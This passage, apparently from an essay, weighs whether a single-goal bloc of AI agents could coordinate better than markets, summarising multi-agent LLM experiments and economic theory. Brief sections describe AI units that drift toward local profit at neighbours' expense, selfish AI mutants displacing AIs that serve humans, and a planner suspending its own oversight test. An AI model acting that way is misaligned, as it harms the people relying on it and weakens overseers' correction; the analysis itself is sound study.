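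### An evacuation with four clues

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran such a test in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using a set of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. They borrowed the design from psychologists, who have used it on human groups since 1985. All members of a group receive some shared facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives a clue that nobody else has, and the right answer becomes clear only when the group puts the clues together.

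In one task, four agents have to decide where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, and that East Town, beyond a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a driveway and some walking trails lead to North Hill, that a mudslide has blocked the trails, and that the villagers would have to stay in a school there with little privacy. North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice.

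The first agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these clues rule out West City. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. These two clues rule out East Town. North Hill is the right answer because its driveway is still open. But each agent has only one of the two clues needed to rule out a location, so none can work out the answer alone.

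Li and colleagues tested 15 models, usually in groups of four copies with the facts scattered among them. After discussion, the agents chose the right answer 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in groups, scored 67 per cent in a group and 98 per cent when it had all the facts. On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested groups of four people, who scored 38.5 per cent after discussion and 60.4 per cent with all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 and 73.3 per cent on the same tasks, so scattering the facts lowered its score more than it lowered people's.

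The agents could draw the right conclusion once they had the clues. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7 per cent of the time when they discussed freely, and 92.6 per cent when every agent had to disclose everything it knew in its first message. In free discussion, agents often agreed on an answer before the clues had come up. Talking for longer didn't solve this, and GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15.

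General advice helped only a little. On the three tasks that people also tried, telling the GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed raised their score from 23 to 37 per cent, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47. A more specific procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 80 per cent and the scores of two Gemini models to more than 70 per cent.

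Sharing a goal didn't make the agents share their facts, but a simple rule fixed most of the problem, and a bloc can impose such a rule on all its agents at once. The test was harder than necessary, because the agents didn't normally know that their facts differed and could write only one or two sentences at a time. But it was too easy in that each agent had very little to disclose. An agent that runs a port would have to pick out what others need from thousands of facts, and the agents in HiddenBench did this badly even with a handful.

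Larger groups generally gained less from talking. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, since groups of six gained 20 points and groups of five only 6. Each of these larger sizes had only five tasks, too few to show how quickly performance falls as a group grows.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that steers the discussion. After each message, it estimates how much the agents disagree, how much new evidence has come up, and whether they are agreeing too early. It then chooses the kind of message that comes next and the agent that sends it. To bring out new evidence, for example, it picks the agent that has spoken least, since that agent probably still has an unused clue. In tests with 12 models, the controller improved accuracy over fixed speaking orders,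 and the agents it steered sometimes did better than agents that had all the facts from the start.

This controller never sees the private clues, so a headquarters might improve its agents' decisions without collecting what they know. But the method uses a lot of computing, because to check a choice, the system has the agents play out every available option and keeps only one. It also scores the options by how the discussion is going, which doesn't guarantee that the group will reach the right answer.

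Both studies came out before the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at pooling facts. But better reasoning alone may not be enough. In HiddenBench, several versions of GPT-5 reasoned well when they had all the facts, but in groups they did hardly any better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Managers and discussions among equals

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with several kinds of team, all with the same tools and total computing budget. In a central team, one agent divides up the task and combines the others' results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals until they agree. In the main tests, all the agents in a team ran on the same model. The table gives average success rates in per cent for five of the six types of task.

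| Task | One agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 61 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 49 |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 33 |

The type of task mattered much more than the type of team. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes only a short series of steps. A single agent can look up the recipe for a wall, put six blocks in place and make the wall. In a centrally coordinated team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third made the wall.

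Teams also used much of their computing budget to communicate. A single agent took about 7 turns on average and a central team about 28, which left each member with less computing for the task. Some errors came purely from coordination, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job. Kim and colleagues put the rate of these errors at 1.8 per cent in central teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralised teams, and 12.4 per cent in teams that had both a manager and direct communication between members.

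The most reliable finding was that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds at a task about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, there may be less reason to divide one task among several copies. But a bloc would need many agents mainly because it operates in many places, whereas the agents in these tests had access to the same information. The study is therefore good evidence about dividing work but much weaker evidence about scattered knowledge. It also used models from 2025 and only 20 tasks for each of the two software tests.

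In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) also used identical agents and changed only how the team divided its work. Teams of up to five agents had to complete twenty programming tasks, some of which depended on others. In one version the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose tasks themselves and sent each other messages.

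Teams with assigned tasks had a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent. For teams that chose their own tasks, the figure was 0.88, so they typically took longer than one agent working alone. They also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4. Although the agents shared the goal of making the program work, they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work, and started on functions that relied on unfinished ones.

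Even perfect coordination would have limited benefits, because some tasks can't start until others finish. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, then s agents can be at most

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. For five agents, that is about 3.6 times if 90 per cent of the work can proceed in parallel, and only 1.7 times if half of it can. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies equally to agents with separate owners.

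Teams that chose their own tasks coped better with slow members, because faster agents could take over unfinished work. In each round, the slowest agent typically finished 1.4 seconds after the average in these teams, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned tasks. The assigned teams had an advantage that a real headquarters might lack, because the researchers already knew which tasks depended on which and could divide up the work without having to find this out first.

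Central plans do worse when conditions change. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots with different abilities worked on tasks that could change partway through, and a decentralised team succeeded more often than a team with a central planner. In one case the planner misjudged how far the work had got, and all its robots stood idle. However, the study compared two complete systems, which may have differed in other ways.

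Teams can also combine the two approaches. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes agents that keep a shared list of tasks and their dependencies, and update it as they work. Such a list could prevent many of the conflicts over files without a manager. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats centralisation as a matter of degree. It keeps the model and the set of agents the same and varies the probability that a piece of work goes to the decentralised part of the system. Researchers have rarely tested such mixtures under equal conditions, though a large bloc would almost certainly use one.

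### Bidding among copies of one model

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which all agents run on the same unchanged model and differ only in their instructions. One agent might plan, another calculate and a third check the result. At each step, every agent decides whether its skill fits the situation, and the highest bidder among those that qualify acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action earns.

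Suppose the planner bids 2, the calculator bids 5 and the checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the calculator, gaining 3. The calculator pays 5 and receives 8 from the checker, also gaining 3. The checker pays 8 and collects the 10, gaining 2. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 and the other two still profit. But a checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and the calculator then loses its buyer. Over many tasks, gains and losses pass back along the chain, much as resale prices passed back credit in the market that Gemp and colleagues built.

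The computer scientist John Holland proposed this payment rule in 1985 and called it the bucket brigade. In the 1990s Eric Baum used it in a program called the Hayek machine, in which simple rules held wealth and bid for the right to act. Qi and colleagues replaced the bidding rules with language-model agents.

In this market, a fixed rule sets each agent's bid. A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest rival, which guarantees it one trial, and its bid then stays the same. An agent that bids more than its actions bring in eventually goes bankrupt. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions and makes modified copies of the richest ones. Qi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the surviving bids end up close to what the right to act is worth. They also tried letting the model set the bids, but the fixed rule worked better. Baum had found that adjustable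 bids could lead to speculative bubbles.

The agents' wealth is only a record of how useful they have been, so this market, like the auctions among robots, works without separate owners. It is less clear whether the market does better than a single agent.

On a set of maths problems, the market averaged 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single agent with the same model and no restrictions, though its best run reached 57.0 per cent. The market's agents were handicapped by a limit of about 128 tokens at a time, and they had scored 15.9 per cent before training. On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5 per cent even though each of its agents had only one of four tools, while a single agent with all four scored 45.0 per cent. In a chip-design test, scored by multiplying the energy a design used by the time it took, the market did about 9 per cent better than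 a single agent.

Qi and colleagues then removed one part of the finance market at a time. The average fell from 52.5 per cent to 48.0 without the auction, to 33.5 when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 when it stopped replacing failed agents with revised ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from trying new agents and keeping the ones that worked. A bloc could do that without an auction, but it would need another way to measure each agent's contribution.

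In a further test, the researchers added an agent with all four tools to the finance market. The number of copies of this agent rose briefly and then fell back to one, while the specialists kept multiplying. Its instructions had become long and general, whereas the specialists had developed precise rules for narrow problems. This suggests that even copies of one model can benefit from specialising.

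However, John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that these markets had only 10 to 17 agents and that a comparison with equal computing budgets is still to come. Until then, we can't tell how much of the improvement over a single agent came from the market and how much from extra computing.

### Honest agents can misjudge themselves

A fixed rule set the bids in that market, but in many markets bidders have to estimate what they can do and what it will cost. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether AI models can make such estimates. They asked six models how likely they were to solve each of 93 programming tasks and how many tokens they would need, then compared the answers with what the models did.

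All six models solved between 75 and 81 per cent of the tasks, but their average stated confidence ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Four of the six would have forecast their results more accurately by giving the average success rate for every task. Their estimates of computing use were even less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bid at which each model would expect to break even. If a task costs c to attempt, failure carries a penalty of $2, and the model thinks it will succeed with probability p, that bid is

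(c + 2(1 − p))/p.

If an attempt costs 5 cents, GPT-5.2, with its average confidence of 63 per cent, would have to bid about $1.24, and Gemini 3 Pro, with 93 per cent, about $0.21. Both models solved 81 per cent of the tasks, so each should have bid about $0.54 on average. In simulated auctions with a maximum price between zero and $1, Gemini won 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5 per cent.

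Nothing in the question rewarded the models for exaggerating, so a bloc's honest agents could make the same mistakes. Such mistakes would affect central planning as well as internal markets, because a planner that asks its units what they can do relies on the same estimates.

Experience can correct part of the error. When Fradkin and Krishnan told the models how they had done on other tasks, average confidence rose from 73 to 81 per cent, close to the actual success rate of 79 per cent. But average profits in the simulated auctions hardly changed, because the models still had trouble telling which tasks they could solve. A bloc could keep complete records of all its agents' results and use them to correct the agents' estimates. Separate owners might hide bad results, though a shared rating system could give them some of the same benefit.

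Fradkin and Krishnan also built a working market in which the six models bid for 50 programming tasks. If the first model failed a task, a different one could try it. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24 with the same number of attempts. To test whether the bidding had helped, they replaced it with a central router, a single model that assigned the tasks. The models solved 27 tasks with the router and only 23 in a new run of the market. When the bidders knew their own past results, the market solved 28.

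The two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, which is as large as the gaps between the methods, so this experiment doesn't show whether bidding or central assignment is better. Working conditions made a bigger difference. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, but only 24 when it had to submit each attempt in one go. A bloc might gain more from giving each agent better tools than from improving how it assigns tasks.

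In Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Krishnan also compared a market, a manager and a single model on 15 tasks. The market and the single model both averaged 7.2 out of 10, but the market cost $1.34 in total and the single model cost $1.69. The manager, which divided each task among three workers and then revised the result, averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33.

The market did best on reasoning problems, scoring 7.1 against the single model's 5.1, mostly because only the market answered one probability question correctly. The single model did best overall on programming tasks because it could work with the whole design at once. The manager did best on a task that split neatly into parts. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the three methods, but the costs show how expensive it can be to have a manager divide the work and combine the results.

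Krishnan thought the market did well despite poor bidding because when one model failed, a different one could try the task. A bloc of copies of one model would lose some of that benefit, and a bloc with several models would have to learn what each does well.

### What each experiment holds constant

Some of these studies changed only how the agents coordinated, while others also changed the agents. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied 25 agents, built on five models, that did not share a goal and traded work for separate owners. Buyers had to pay only half of the agreed price and could decide after delivery whether to pay the rest. The agents completed useful work, but disputes over payment persisted even though reputations and past payments were on record. A bloc of agents with one goal would not have these disputes.

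| Experiment | Shared goal? | Models in a team | Main thing varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | One | Who has which facts, and how agents share them |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | One in the main tests | Single agent or type of team |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Yes | One | Assigned or self-chosen tasks |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes | One | Parts of the internal market |
| Fradkin and Krishnan, router test | Yes | Six | Bidding or central assignment |
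| Strange Loop Canon | Yes | Several in the market | Method and mix of models |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Five | Market rules and types of agent |

The comparison by Mieczkowski and colleagues is the cleanest test of coordination, because the agents, the goal and the tasks stayed the same. The router test also kept its six models the same, but its results were too noisy to be of much use. Krishnan's comparison is harder to interpret, because it compared a single model with a market that could draw on several.

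None of these experiments measures how much a shared goal helps, because none changes only the goal. A direct test could give two groups of identical agents the same scattered facts and the same amount of computing power. One group would pursue a joint score, while each agent in the other would pursue its own score and could trade with the rest. The difference in total output would show how much the shared goal helped. Repeating the test with more agents and more facts would show whether that benefit grows or shrinks.

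## Whether a bloc can test its plans without outside rivals

Agents that pool their facts perfectly can still carry out a bad plan. A company usually learns that its plan is bad by losing money, because it pays outside prices for what it buys and competes with other sellers for its customers. Murray Rothbard argued in 1962 that a firm loses this signal when it absorbs a whole market, and that this limits how large any firm can grow.

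### The Jones Company

In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard imagines the Jones Manufacturing Company, which makes a product in two stages, each lasting a year. It spends 100 ounces of gold on the first stage and 15 on the second, then sells the product for 140. The interest rate is 5 per cent. Jones is making money, but these totals don't show which stage earns it.

Suppose other firms sell the half-finished good for 103. Jones can then treat its first stage as a business that spent 100 and sold its output for 103, a return of 3 per cent, which is less than Jones could have earned by lending the money. The second stage turned 118 into 140, a return of about 19 per cent (Rothbard gives 29, apparently a slip). Jones should therefore consider closing the first stage and buying half-finished goods from other firms.

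Rothbard argues that if nobody else makes the half-finished good, Jones can't do this calculation, and any price it chooses is "only an arbitrary symbol". A firm that owned every factory would have this problem everywhere. He thinks calculation is impossible under socialism because one agent directs all the resources, so it would also be impossible for a single private owner.

Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, points out that this problem, like the one Mises raised, would remain even if every agent were perfectly loyal. He adds that the outside market can be small, since Rothbard's argument requires only one other producer. A firm also doesn't need an internal market, as long as it can look up outside prices.

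Real companies sometimes manage without outside prices. They value a part at its cost plus a margin, or let two divisions bargain over it. Klein expected companies that do this to perform worse in the long run, but found little research on whether they do. He also noted that innovative firms are more likely to use parts that nobody else makes. Some of these firms do very well, so lacking an outside price doesn't by itself make a company fail.

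### From outside prices to none

A bloc that buys 1 per cent of the world's steel can use the outside price just as Jones does. If it dominates a market, though, it also has to account for how its own purchases raise the price. Suppose outside suppliers charge 4 + q/100 for each bearing when the bloc buys q of them. If it buys 600, the price is 10. Buying one more raises the price of the other 600 by 0.01 each, so the extra bearing adds about 16 to the bloc's total bill. A unit that looked only at the listed price would order too many.

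Headquarters can correct for this if it knows how suppliers respond. A harder problem is that the price now depends largely on the bloc's own forecasts. If the bloc overestimates how many bearings it will need, its orders push the price up, and the high price then seems to confirm that bearings are scarce.

A bloc that owns everything has no outside prices and must work out its own. Suppose it has two plants that make the same motors. For each batch, plant A uses 3 tonnes of copper and 1 megawatt-hour of electricity, while plant B uses 1 tonne and 4 megawatt-hours. Plant B is better if a tonne of copper would do more for the bloc's goal elsewhere than 1.5 megawatt-hours. The bloc can find this out from its other units, as the coordinator did when it divided computing time. These prices are based on physical results and the bloc's own goal, so Rothbard was wrong to call any such number arbitrary.

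However, his example also shows that while a bloc can calculate the best use of the methods it knows, its internal prices won't reveal a better method that none of its agents has tried. With interest, Jones's half-finished good costs 105 to make. If Jones calculated a price from its own methods, it would get 105, and the first stage would appear to break even. The outside price of 103 shows that somebody else has found a cheaper way to make the good.

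Soviet planners could also check their work against the foreign products they copied, as the economist Richard Ericson noted in a passage Klein quotes. A bloc that owned everything would have no such check. Rothbard's argument therefore gives good reason to worry about how the bloc would find its mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the bloc couldn't calculate.

### A fast planner and a slow test

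The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that planning needs a second, slower test that measures what finally matters, which for a company is whether it goes bankrupt. Companies plan internally because planning is faster and wastes less than trial and error. But a planner relies on measures that may be wrong, such as the number of people who use a product each day.

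A company may make a billion decisions before it goes bankrupt, and the bankruptcy doesn't show which ones were mistakes, such as hiring the wrong accountant or putting its headquarters in the wrong city. But a company can't avoid bankruptcy forever by arguing that its plans are sound, so bankruptcy eventually removes firms that relied on misleading internal measures.

Branwen gives an example from AI research, in which DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. The agents learned quickly from points they earned during a match, but an agent can collect many points while its team loses. The training system therefore compared agents by their wins after each set of matches and replaced the less successful ones with altered copies of the more successful ones. It also adjusted how much each kind of point counted for each agent. Selecting by wins kept the agents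 from learning to collect points at the expense of winning, though wins alone would have taught them very slowly.

Branwen thinks pain does a similar job for people. Researchers once built gloves and socks that detected heat and pressure and warned patients who couldn't feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. A headquarters that could suspend its own test whenever a plan seemed important enough might behave the same way.

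Human companies can't copy themselves, so the most efficient ones don't take over the economy, and a large failing company can survive for decades. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that AI firms could copy whatever works, which would make selection much more powerful. He still expects them to need profit and loss as an external test, since a firm that grows too large may lose touch with its market. He also suggests that such a firm could select among its own departments, giving more money and computing power to those that perform well. A bloc with no market around it would have only this internal selection, and it would have to decide for itself what counts as good performance.

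### Testing for a goal other than profit

Profit directly measures the goal of a firm whose owner wants money, but it is a biased test for a bloc that wants to prevent as many deaths from disease as possible. Profit depends on what patients can pay, so it is biased even while the bloc still has outside customers. Such a bloc would do better to count deaths, using hospital records rather than the model that drew up the plan. The planners shouldn't be able to change the count.

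The bloc also needs something to compare its results with. If a new plan raises energy output by 6 per cent, that result alone doesn't show whether another plan would have raised it by 9. In a market, rival firms provide some of this comparison. A bloc could make its own comparisons by assigning different plans to different regions at random.

Suppose growth varies between regions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the plan. With five regions on each of two plans, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a plan that added 2 points could easily look useless. With fifty regions on each plan, the standard error falls to 0.6, and the improvement would probably be obvious.

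A bloc that assigns plans to its regions at random might learn more from the results than a market learns from competing firms. Its regional agents would accept whichever plan they were given and report the results honestly. Separate firms choose their own strategies and often hide how well those strategies worked, so an outsider can't easily tell a good strategy from a good location.

Some decisions don't allow trials of this kind. A bloc can't build fifty versions of a continental power grid, and regions that share a grid affect each other's results. If the goal is to have as much energy as possible in fifty years, the final result comes too late to guide the choice, so the bloc has to judge plans by early signs that may mislead it. And if the agents are copies of one model, they may overlook the same flaw in every plan they try.

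Bankruptcy works as a test only because other companies survive. If one plan covers the whole economy and fails badly, no part is left that did things differently. A cautious bloc would therefore keep some regions on other plans even when it was fairly sure which plan was best.

### Closing a division

Klein stresses that, for Mises, the hardest decisions in an economy were which lines of business to start, expand and close. The same concern was behind Shah's objection that Dai's divisions would "live or die as a group". If they did, the firm could no longer learn from which companies succeed or fail at the same task.

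Dai replied that each division can keep its own accounts. The firm can then close a division if its losses outweigh its benefits to the rest of the company. For example, a repair unit that loses 10 a year but saves other units 15 should stay open, and one that saves them only 5 should close. Dai admitted that these benefits may be tricky to judge. In a bloc, the other units would try to give an honest figure, but they may not know what would have broken without the repairs.

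Shah then explained that he had pictured each division as a monopoly, because a firm saves money by merging units that do the same work. The firm would have to keep an inefficient division if it had nobody else to do the job. But he wasn't sure that divisions would become monopolies.

A bloc could keep two divisions for the same job. Suppose this adds 5 per cent to costs at first, but comparing the two lets the bloc cut costs by 1 per cent a year more than it could with one division. After about five years, the pair would cost less to run than the single division would have. The comparison works even if both divisions have the same owner, as long as they use different methods.

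### Why a centre keeps funding failures

Even a centre that knows a project is failing may keep funding it. The economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint, after studying socialist enterprises whose losses the state kept covering. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a funder's inability to hold an enterprise to a fixed budget, so that the enterprise gets more money than would have seemed efficient at the start.

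Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show how sunk costs can cause this. In their model, a good project takes one year and a poor one takes two, and each year costs 1. The project's leader knows which kind it is, but the bank finds out only after paying for the first year.

Suppose a poor project needs 2 in funding, in two installments of 1, and pays 6 if it succeeds. The bank can give it a success probability of a by spending 6a² on supervision. The bank does best with a = 1/2, which brings in 3 on average and costs 1.5, leaving 1.5. This is less than the 2 in funding, so the bank would not knowingly start the project. But once it has spent the first 1, spending another 1 brings in 1.5, so the bank continues funding the project. Project leaders gain from finishing, perhaps in reputation or perks, and lose if the project stops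 halfway. They can foresee that the bank will provide the second installment, so they propose poor projects as well as good ones.

Now suppose the bank has only 1 to lend, and the leader has to ask a second bank for the rest. The second bank can't see how well the first has supervised the project. If it expects a 1/2 chance of success, it asks for 2 out of the 6 to get its money back on average. The first bank then gets only 4 from a success, so it supervises less, and the chance falls to 1/3. The second bank expects this and asks for 3, which reduces supervision again. As this reasoning repeats, the chance falls to 1/4, then 1/6, then zero, so the second bank refuses to lend and leaders of poor projects don't apply.

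Small lenders do better here because they can't rely on each other's work. But Maskin points out that a central bank might also deter poor projects by getting a reputation for refusing. The models assume it can't, without explaining why.

In a bloc, most of this problem disappears. A project leader who shares the bloc's goal gains nothing from finishing a poor project and would say at the start that it was poor. This would save the bloc the 0.5 that the bank loses on average. Dewatripont and Maskin note that a centre that cares about everyone's welfare would refinance projects even more readily than a profit-seeking bank, because it would also count the project leader's gain. That reason doesn't apply in a bloc, where project leaders have no separate gain.

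The bloc would also avoid a weakness of small lenders. In an extended version of the model, some very profitable projects take two years. After one year, lenders can't tell them from poor ones, so they may refuse to keep funding either, and capable leaders choose quick projects that are worth less. A bloc could believe a leader who said that a project needed another year.

Sometimes nobody knows at the start whether a project is good. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes Yingyi Qian and Xu's model of research, in which project leaders learn this along the way. Suppose the research costs 1, development costs 2, and the expected payoff is 4. During the research, the leader discovers that development will need an extra 2.5. A loyal leader would say so after the research, and the centre could stop the project and lose only 1. A selfish leader says nothing until the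 centre has spent the 2 for development. The centre then pays the extra 2.5 to get the 4, and loses 1.5 overall.

Maskin and Xu use this model to explain why Soviet planners did better in aerospace than in computers. The planners couldn't stop bad projects once they had started, so they had to screen them in advance, which worked only where the science was well understood. A bloc could start many uncertain projects and drop most of them, much as a market does.

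A loyal leader can still be wrong. Suppose one reports every year that another payment of 1 will finish a project worth 1.5. Each payment looks sensible, yet after six years the bloc has spent 6. Honest agents misjudge their chances, as Fradkin and Krishnan found, so the bloc should check its records to see how often such promises come true. If only half do, the next payment of 1 returns 0.75 on average, and the bloc should stop.

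### Selection that favours the wrong units

Separate accounts can also create a new problem if the bloc copies the units that make the most profit on their own accounts and closes the rest. All its agents start out loyal, but small differences appear as they learn on the job or as the bloc tries out altered copies. A unit that skips maintenance its neighbours rely on will show more profit than one that does the maintenance, so the bloc will make more copies of the unit that skips it, even if no agent ever decided to put local profit first.

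How quickly unhelpful units spread depends on how often the bloc selects. Suppose units that help their neighbours grow by 8 per cent per round of selection, while unhelpful units grow by 10 per cent. If the unhelpful units start at 1 per cent of the total, they reach half after about 250 rounds. That would take about 250 years with yearly reviews, but about eight months with daily copying.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a general reason for this, using a model in which serving humans reduces an AI's own replication. If that service benefits every AI lineage, the helpful ones gain no advantage over the others. Helpful behaviour can survive if humans reward only the AIs that help. Similarly, a bloc would have to credit each unit with what it does for the others, which Dai found hard to judge.

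Having the units police each other may not work reliably. In simulations in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), selfish mutants quickly replaced agents that were simply generous to humans. Agents that also enforced good behaviour on others lasted longer, but their numbers collapsed more steeply once selfish agents became established.

Both of these studies model AIs that serve humans, not units of one organisation. No experiment seems to have tested whether selecting units by local profit weakens a goal they started out sharing. The closest is probably *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), in which language-model agents answer arithmetic problems and market success determines which of them shape the next generation. The agents compete blindly and have no opportunity to scheme, so the experiment tests selection fairly cleanly, but it doesn't test loyalty to a common goal. *Alignment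 by Socialization* (2026) studies agents under selection that must choose between advancing their task and following rules. Economy of Minds, the market built by Qi and colleagues, selects agents by wealth, but its task scores don't show whether a successful agent would harm units outside the market.

A bloc could reduce the danger by copying a successful plant's methods but staffing the new plant with fresh copies of the original system, though this has the same drawback as Shulman's remedy for drifting values. It could also select whole groups of units by what they contribute to the shared goal, as DeepMind's system selected players by wins instead of points. A unit that harmed its neighbours would then lower its own group's score. But a thousand units in groups of twenty would give the bloc only fifty results to compare, so it would take longer to find out which methods work.

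## How much advantage is left over markets that also use AI

Many of the losses a bloc avoids occur in human firms, where managers lobby for promotion and hide spare capacity from headquarters. But by the time anyone could build such a bloc, its competitors would have capable AI too, so the fair comparison is with separate owners whose agents are as good as the bloc's.

### What AI agents save for separate owners

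The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market help determine what firms do for themselves. These include the costs of finding out prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents could do all of this work very cheaply. An agent can compare thousands of suppliers where a person would look at a few. It can start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead, because the wait takes up nobody's time.

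Agents could also make better market rules practical. Deferred acceptance, a method from 1962, can match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The side that makes the proposals also has no reason to lie about its preferences. But each worker has to rank every employer, and hardly anyone would rank a thousand. An agent could produce the ranking from a short description of what its owner likes.

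The largest saving may come inside each firm. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers could design agents that don't want to shirk, so an owner would not need to monitor their effort. If Shah was right that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than other coordination costs, separate owners can get much of the bloc's advantage by replacing their managers with loyal agents.

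Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each active in many industries. The bloc's rivals would then be almost as unified internally as the bloc, so the bloc would save only on dealings between owners. But those dealings might become more wasteful, because a firm with few possible partners can't easily switch to another.

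### Bargaining with secrets

Even if an AI agent never lies, its owner could still mislead it. If she would pay up to 80 for a repair, she could tell the agent that her limit was 60.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's example implies a bargaining loss of about 16 per cent, whether or not the traders are people. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that such impossibility results recur in markets of AI agents, and that a designer can only choose where the loss falls.

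Tests with AI agents have found fairly small losses. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations in which buyer and seller each had a secret limit. When a deal could benefit both, the agents reached one 86 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its role. Counting missed deals probably overstates the loss. In the 16 per cent example, the traders miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones.

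Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible gains. The weakest group achieved 91.0 per cent, and in 19.2 per cent of its negotiations one side accepted a contract that lost it money. Across all models, the share of possible gains lost rose to 33.8 per cent when, as a stress test, Liang and Xu cut the value of a deal by 10 to 60 per cent for each round of delay. A round between AI agents takes seconds, so real delays would probably reduce the value far less.

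But owners may not leave their agents this cooperative. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which each owner chooses a tougher agent than would be best for both sides. Liang and Xu found that how patient agents were instructed to be largely determined how they divided the gains, which gives owners a reason to ask for more patience. Two patient agents took an average of 3.4 rounds to agree, compared with 2.6 when the buyer was very impatient. When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models on examples of negotiation, the models roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals.

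### Bargaining without secrets

Different aims can lead to worse results even when nobody has anything to hide. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model, each submitted a single price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

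Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains from trade when the agents knew only who valued the good most and who could supply it most cheaply, but 64.1 per cent when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. The extra information led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. For example, if a seller with a cost of 40 asks for 70 and a buyer with a value of 80 offers 50, they don't trade and lose a gain of 40.

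These auctions were harsh because nobody could revise a price. In another test, two agents could talk while they exchanged goods, and exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's result only from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent. Some other models did better with exact information. But when a mediator with all the facts proposed the exchange with the largest total gain, the result was close to the maximum.

The mediator experiment is probably the closest test so far of the value of a shared goal, but it doesn't isolate that effect because the mediator also replaced two negotiators with a single planner. Separate owners could use a mediator too, but outside an experiment they would have a reason to lie to it.

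### Promises and deals among many parties

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether AI agents keep their promises. Two players had to cross a board by paying coloured chips, and often each needed chips that only the other had. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they failed to pay 32 per cent of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Their joint score averaged 77 per cent of the maximum with these promises and 89 per cent with contracts that software enforced.

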